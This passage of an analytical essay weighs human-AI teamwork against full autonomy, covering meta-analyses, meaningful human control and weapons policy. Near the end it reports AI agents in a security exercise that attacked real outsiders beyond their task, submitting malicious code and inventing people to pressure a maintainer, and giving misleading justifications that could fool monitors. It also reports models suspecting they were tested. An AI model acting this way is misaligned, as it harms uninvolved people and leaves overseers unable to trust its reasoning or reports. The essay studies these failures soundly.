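Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The others show that AI helps people, but not whether adding people improves on the AI alone. The 171 results may also be unusual in some way. Agents that extract data make mistakes, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because the studies had to be peer-reviewed, they mostly tested older models. Newer models would probably outperform people on more of the tasks, which would make synergy harder to achieve.

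A small part of the deficit may be a statistical artifact, because the party labeled "better" is whichever scored higher, and a higher score can reflect luck as well as ability. If two equally able parties each had 50 scores, the higher average would exceed their true ability by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is too little to explain a *g* of −0.35.

### Advice is not designed teamwork

A supporter of coactive design can reply that hardly any of these experiments tested it. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then decided. Both parties did the whole job, and the person had to choose between the results. Nobody had asked which steps each party was good at, or what the person would need to see in order to help.

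The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that neither party could do alone. The hose task was one of them, since the robot couldn't find the hose and the operator couldn't keep the robot upright. Teamwork has its clearest benefit in hard dependencies like this, so leaving them out makes human-machine combinations look worse than they are across all work. As machines improve, however, fewer tasks will need both parties.

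This reply shows that the meta-analyses don't refute coactive design, but evidence is still needed that designed teamwork helps. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Synergy in these experiments averaged 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the arrangement helped or hurt. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labor did better than others on both augmentation and synergy. However, experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, and the analysis describes the result as exploratory.

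The result also only partly supports the essay, because giving each party its own part of the task is function allocation, which the essay describes as inadequate. The close, continuous collaboration that Johnson and colleagues recommend remains largely untested against an AI system working alone.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of comparisons between people and AI, similarly concludes that where AI is already stronger at decisions that can be scored, adding a person has repeatedly made results worse "unless the collaboration is deliberately designed". The review relies heavily on the 2024 meta-analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

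The best recent evidence that people and AI together can beat either alone comes from medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were significantly more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, and groups with several of each did best. People and models tended to make different errors, which canceled out.

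If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote will be right almost 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, voting doesn't improve their accuracy. A human judge can therefore make a group more accurate without being its most accurate member.

But this kind of group needs hardly any teamwork. The study combined diagnoses that people and models had made separately, so no doctor had to decide when to trust a machine, which is where the hotel reviewers failed. The result supports the claim that people and machines do best together, at least for diagnosing written cases. It also suggests that combining their separate opinions can sometimes work better than having them confer.

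### Whether machines would stay narrow

Bradshaw and colleagues also based their case for teamwork on a forecast that machines would long remain narrow in reasoning, perception and social abilities. They called this a "fundamental asymmetry" because people, though fallible, would supply the observation, learning and sensitivity to context that make a work system resilient.

The forecast has turned out to be wrong about reasoning. A single language model can now write software, draft a contract and explain a medical scan. AI has solved famous mathematical problems, and the best agents can finish some software tasks that would take a person a week. Few people expected this in 2013, so the forecast was reasonable at the time.

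It has held up better in other areas. Visual perception caused most of the errors that Google's researchers recorded on easy questions. The OpenClaw agents often failed to detect situations they couldn't handle, and the models that don't mention a missing file fail socially as well as technically. But these are separate weaknesses, and each may shrink with the next model, so they don't establish a lasting division between two kinds of mind.

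Johnson later made a case that relies less on the forecast. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, acknowledged that AI was moving into areas no machine had entered before. They still argued that developers should build AI systems to be competent teammates, and that this goal should influence which abilities developers work on and how.

Their argument is stronger where people contribute information than where they contribute skill. The operator in the Robotics Challenge helped by recognizing a hose, which better software can do instead. The manager with the missing sales file helps by knowing where the file is. A more intelligent agent would still not know that, though it could find the file itself if the manager gave it access to the right folder. More access may not be enough when an agent needs to know which of two acceptable designs a customer prefers, because the customer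 may not decide until someone asks.

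## Full autonomy as a goal

Myth 7 is that full autonomy is not only possible but always desirable. Even an engineer who accepts that people often have something to contribute can think that machines should eventually do without them. Bradshaw and colleagues answer the myth in just two paragraphs, which rely on their view that full autonomy in the usual sense is "barely possible" and on their table of promised benefits.

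Both supports are weak. The essay shows that no machine is competent at everything, but that doesn't rule out a machine that does one job alone in one place. The table mostly lists problems for people who work alongside a machine, such as pilots who have to reprogram a flight computer just before landing. Several of these problems disappear if nobody works alongside the machine. An advocate of full autonomy could therefore use the table to argue against stopping at partial autonomy. A car without a steering wheel, for instance, avoids the problem of handing control back to an inattentive driver.

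### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that full autonomy is possible and desirable may mean any of four things:

- Machines can do some tasks with no human help or supervision.
- Machines can do every task this way.
- It is better to have machines do some tasks this way.
- Designers should aim for full autonomy by default, and keep people involved only where they have a particular reason to.

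Some tasks can be done without a person, as a thermostat shows, but not every task can, if only because some require a particular person by definition, such as consenting to one's own surgery.

Bradshaw and colleagues accept that full autonomy is sometimes better, as with distant spacecraft and some factory jobs. The paper's closing paragraph also refers to times when unsupervised activity is "desirable or necessary". Johnson and Bradshaw's robotics team later left a humanoid robot's balance to software.

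The remaining claim, about whether full autonomy should be the default goal, matters most to anyone planning a research program. Showing that full autonomy is not always desirable doesn't settle it. A doctor can be right to prescribe the generic version of a drug by default even if one patient turns out to be allergic to it.

Suppose a company has 100 projects and can't tell in advance which of them suit full autonomy. Full autonomy would gain it $1 million on each of 95 projects and lose money on the other five. If each failure costs $10 million, aiming for full autonomy everywhere leaves the company $45 million ahead. If each costs $30 million, the company ends up $55 million behind. Full autonomy isn't always desirable in either case, but it is a good default only in the first. The company breaks even if each failure costs $19 million, so it needs to know how much its rare failures would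 cost. It could also pay to find out which projects are unsuitable, and then it would hardly need a default.

"The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems" contains no estimate of this kind. It does say that machines capable only of independent work "aren't enough" in complex and uncertain domains, which amounts to a different default for those domains.

### Two papers against building fully autonomous agents

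Opponents of full autonomy have since made longer arguments. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made one in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". These agents are at the top of a five-level scale, on which each level leaves more decisions to the model and fewer to the developer's program. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At the next three, it chooses which path the program takes, then which tools to use, then whether to carry on with another step.

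Their argument has three premises:

1. The more control people give up to an agent, the more risks arise.
2. An agent that can write and run any code could override the limits people set. On the lower steps developers control which code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against this, because agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

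To support the first premise, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They then judged how greater autonomy affects each value. The resulting checklist is useful, but they didn't measure any of the risks. They also found that some benefits grow with autonomy, including efficiency and the relevance of results to the user, which is hard to reconcile with "no clear benefit". An agent that can write new code can do a job that nobody has built a tool for. A person could review the code before it runs, but then the benefit depends on how long the review takes and how many mistakes it catches.

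The paper's most vivid example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing the separate warning systems. This is a very good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be catastrophic and people still had minutes to check. But it is little help in deciding whether an agent that arranges meetings should be fully autonomous.

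In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) define full autonomy differently. They take three levels of autonomy from earlier work on intelligent control. A system at the first level pursues objectives that people set, one at the second adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They define full autonomy as the third level "without responsible human oversight". They give 12 arguments against it, including that an AI system might replace the goal people gave it with one that endangers humanity, and that systems trained on human data inherit human faults such as prejudice and deception. They refuse to put a time limit on their position because some of the arguments would hold however good the technology became.

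The two definitions pick out different machines, and neither matches the plain sense of working with no help or supervision.

| System | No help or supervision | Mitchell and colleagues | Adewumi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home thermostat | Fully autonomous | Not | Not |
| Coding agent sealed inside one computer, with nobody checking it | Fully autonomous | Not, if the seal holds | Not |
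| OpenClaw agent with an unrestricted command line and an owner who often steps in | Not | Fully autonomous | Not |
| Agent that chooses its own goals and answers to nobody | Fully autonomous | Only if it also writes and runs code without set limits | Fully autonomous |

Someone could support both papers and still build driverless taxis. Adewumi and colleagues say that they do not oppose autonomous AI as such. Their definition also makes their position easy to accept, since few people would defend a lack of *responsible* oversight. They treat weapons that adapt to their environment as an existential threat if nobody oversees them properly, although such weapons are a level below full autonomy. Their concern there is the damage a weapon can do, which their levels don't measure.

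### The case for leaving people out

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even over an artificial general intelligence. They are replying to people who want full autonomy in order to understand human intelligence, offset human irrationality, or build a general intelligence that could help with climate change and hunger. The practical reasons for full autonomy are harder to dismiss.

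One reason to seek full autonomy is that people can be too slow to respond. A car traveling at 30 miles an hour covers about 130 feet in the three seconds that a quick human reply might take. Communication can also fail completely. Radio signals do not travel far through seawater, and an enemy can jam them on land, so a vehicle that needs permission for each move may be useless when its owner needs it most.

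Supervision also takes a lot of time. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If it handles 40 and she spends a minute checking each, she spends 40 minutes of every hour supervising it and might as well write the replies herself.

Finally, a supervisor can make the results worse, as the assistant did who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 99% of them right. A supervisor catches half of the 100 errors, which is a good performance, but also overrules 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions. That corrects 50 errors and creates 198 new ones. In general, if the machine is right with probability *p*, and the supervisor overrules wrong decisions at rate *b* and right ones at rate *a*, supervision improves accuracy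 only when

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *a*

If a machine's decisions are right 99% of the time, a human supervisor has to be more than 99 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one to improve on that accuracy. Experiments in which people and machines work together suggest that people often fall short of this when the machine is better at the task than they are.

The harm from each kind of mistake also matters. If letting an error through does 100 times as much harm as blocking a correct decision, the same supervisor prevents 5,000 units of harm and causes 198. So a passenger jet and a spam filter can need opposite policies even if their software is equally accurate.

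Full autonomy also has open advocates. Adewumi and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that AI should be fully autonomous, but acknowledged that a system might make wrong decisions while pursuing its performance goals and might be unsafe while it adapts. The founders of Mechanize, a company set up in 2025, said they aimed to fully automate the economy. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

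An automated researcher could still follow an agenda that people set and wait for their approval. But as the machine gets faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the research time. Suppose each experiment takes a day of machine work, followed by a day's wait for a person to approve the next. If the machine becomes ten times as fast, the cycle falls only from 2 days to 1.1. Removing the approval as well would cut it to about two and a half hours. The laboratory therefore has the strongest incentive to stop checking when the research is moving fastest, and errors in AI research can carry over into the next model.

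These arguments make a good case for full autonomy where people are too slow, out of reach or less accurate than the machine, and where mistakes do little harm. They don't justify making it the default for every job, because none of them shows that serious failures are rare enough.

### Who answers for the outcome

Under Myth 1, Bradshaw and colleagues also write that "only people are held responsible for consequences", a premise they don't return to under Myth 7. They add that only people decide how much authority to delegate to machines. The claim about responsibility is nearly right as a description of current practice. Courts don't hold machines responsible, although they do hold companies responsible as well as people.

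The premise requires only that somebody is responsible for the outcome, not that a person supervises the machine. The owner of a factory is responsible for a boiler that explodes at night when nobody is there, and Waymo is responsible for its cars though nobody sits at the wheel. The law can arrange this by holding owners liable whether or not they were careless.

Philosophers have found a harder problem, which they call a responsibility gap. When a complex machine causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves the blame, because it seems unfair to blame people for something they could neither foresee nor influence. A liability rule can settle who pays, but it can't make that person blameworthy. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a review, warns that if people give up control entirely, responsibility becomes so unclear that accountability breaks down.

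The best-known attempt to close the gap is "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues explain its two conditions in *Meaningful human control* (2021), which cites the seven myths to support its own doubts about levels of autonomy. Under the *tracking* condition, the system has to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons, so that its behavior would change if those reasons did. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system has to understand both what it can do and what is morally at stake.

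Having a person at the controls is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. The Patriot crews of 2003 could override their weapon, but their training had not taught them when to doubt it. Engineers who cannot intervene in a distant probe's operation might still understand it thoroughly and build their priorities into it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. By this standard, it would be unfair to blame someone for a system's errors when its decisions came too fast for them to have a real chance of correcting them.

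The theory is hard to apply. Its own supporters admit that it doesn't settle whose reasons count, and critics call the concept ill-defined. Baum and colleagues try to make it practical for AI agents. They think that checking an agent's actions one by one defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing general patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms. They want the owner to do most of the work earlier, in a cycle:

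1. Before the agent starts, the owner writes down its rules, limits and values, and the conditions under which it has to stop and ask.
2. The agent plans and acts within these terms, and a person steps in only when one of the conditions arises.
3. Afterwards the owner inspects the records and the agent's justifications, and revises the terms for next time.

The research leader might let her agent decline invitations but require it to ask before telling a journalist anything about unpublished work. If something goes wrong, she has to answer for it even if she wasn't careless, because she had the chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this "strict moral answerability".

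This fits the essay's premise well and gives an agent a great deal of freedom while it works. But someone can be answerable for a disaster without being able to prevent it. The cycle also depends on the agent following the terms and leaving honest records.

### Autonomous weapons

US weapons policy similarly puts much of the human judgment before the machine acts. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, four months after the Defense Science Board's report, and revised it in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve every target.

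Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some defensive weapons that operators supervise, including those that protect bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle shot by shot. Like the essay, the directive places responsibility on people, requiring those who authorize or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

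"Appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. A commander might launch a drone that attacks any radar of a certain type within a patch of sea for two hours. The commander chooses the radar type, the area and the time, but no particular target. If a civilian ship with a similar radar crosses that patch on average once every 20 hours, there is about a 10% chance that one will appear during the attack. Cutting the time to 12 minutes reduces the chance to 1%. The commander can exercise real judgment by setting these limits, provided that somebody has measured how well the drone distinguishes one radar from another and how much traffic crosses the area.

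Many campaigners want more than this. Adewumi and colleagues cite the roboticist Noel Sharkey, whose conditions for meaningful control include the power to suspend an attack. They also cite Riesen, who in 2022 made a moral case for fully autonomous weapons that can "reliably adhere to the laws of war". They object that Riesen doesn't say whose laws, or how anyone would verify that the weapons follow them reliably. The second objection is stronger, because most of the law of war is widely shared, but nobody can stage a real war to test the weapons beforehand.

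### A capable system that does what nobody wanted

In the essay, machines do harm because they are less capable than people suppose, or because people can't tell what the machines are doing. The essay mentions the danger of a machine "incapable of responding to human direction", but not the danger of one that can follow its instructions and does something else.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across this problem in July 2026. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a security exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, a setup the public doesn't get.

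In ten runs, agents took actions against real people and organizations unconnected to the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

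The test was partly to blame. A faulty prompt in some runs implied that the exercise had no permitted solution, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. But agents also went beyond the exercise in some runs with the correct instructions.

In October, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated further in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replaying the worst case in a simulation without internet access. They inserted up to 16 notes into the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more notes they inserted, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that going ahead would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 notes, it went ahead in all 25 runs. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

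They then tried eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four models did so in between 0.3% and 8% of runs, and two never did. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. All the scenarios were also security challenges, so the rates are little evidence of how the models would behave in ordinary office work.

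These findings are a problem for the cycle that Baum and colleagues propose. If an owner had asked Mythos 5 about its limits, it would often have answered correctly and then taken the wrong action. Its records could also be misleading, because it often justified its actions with bad arguments that the maintainer was a simulated character. One such argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a monitor reading this reasoning may mistake a harmful action for a harmless one.

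### Whether ability can justify freedom

The essay's chart balances freedom against ability, so by that standard a very capable model warrants a lot of freedom. A defender of the chart might reply that Mythos 5 lacked ability, because the task was to solve the exercise within its limits and the model couldn't do that reliably.

This keeps the chart correct by stretching the meaning of ability, but it hides why a model holds back, which a designer needs to know. When Mythos 5 and two other models held back from an attack in the simulated scenarios, they mostly cited a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. Other models mostly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Greater skill would remove the obstacles, so if only obstacles restrain a model, giving it freedom becomes more dangerous as its ability increases.

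A simple calculation separates the two things. Let *m* be the probability that an agent uses means nobody wanted, *V* the value of its work when it doesn't, and *H* the harm when it does. Leaving it alone is worthwhile only if (1 − *m*) × *V* exceeds *m* × *H*, which means

*m* < *V* / (*V* + *H*)

If *V* is 1 and *H* is 10, *m* has to be below about 9%. If a more capable agent does work worth twice as much but could do ten times the harm, *m* has to be below 2%, so that agent needs to be more trustworthy than the old one to deserve the same freedom.

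Ability can be enough where the setting keeps *H* small. Nobody needs to examine the motives of a chess program, because it can only move chess pieces. AISI drew a similar lesson and is adding finer controls on internet access, along with monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Its general security monitoring had raised the alarm only on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action. But isolating an agent enough to make it safe also rules out many of the jobs people want agents to do, such as dealing with customers or maintaining public software.

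Somebody has to estimate *m* for those jobs, and tests are a poor guide to it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made no attack in 300 runs of the simulated scenarios, a much better result than Mythos 5's. However, newer Anthropic models suspected far more often that they were being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement was due to this suspicion. Even if Opus 5.5 suspected nothing and the runs were independent, 300 runs without an attack are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a company that gave the model 10,000 equally difficult security jobs a day could still be responsible for up to about 100 attacks on outsiders daily.
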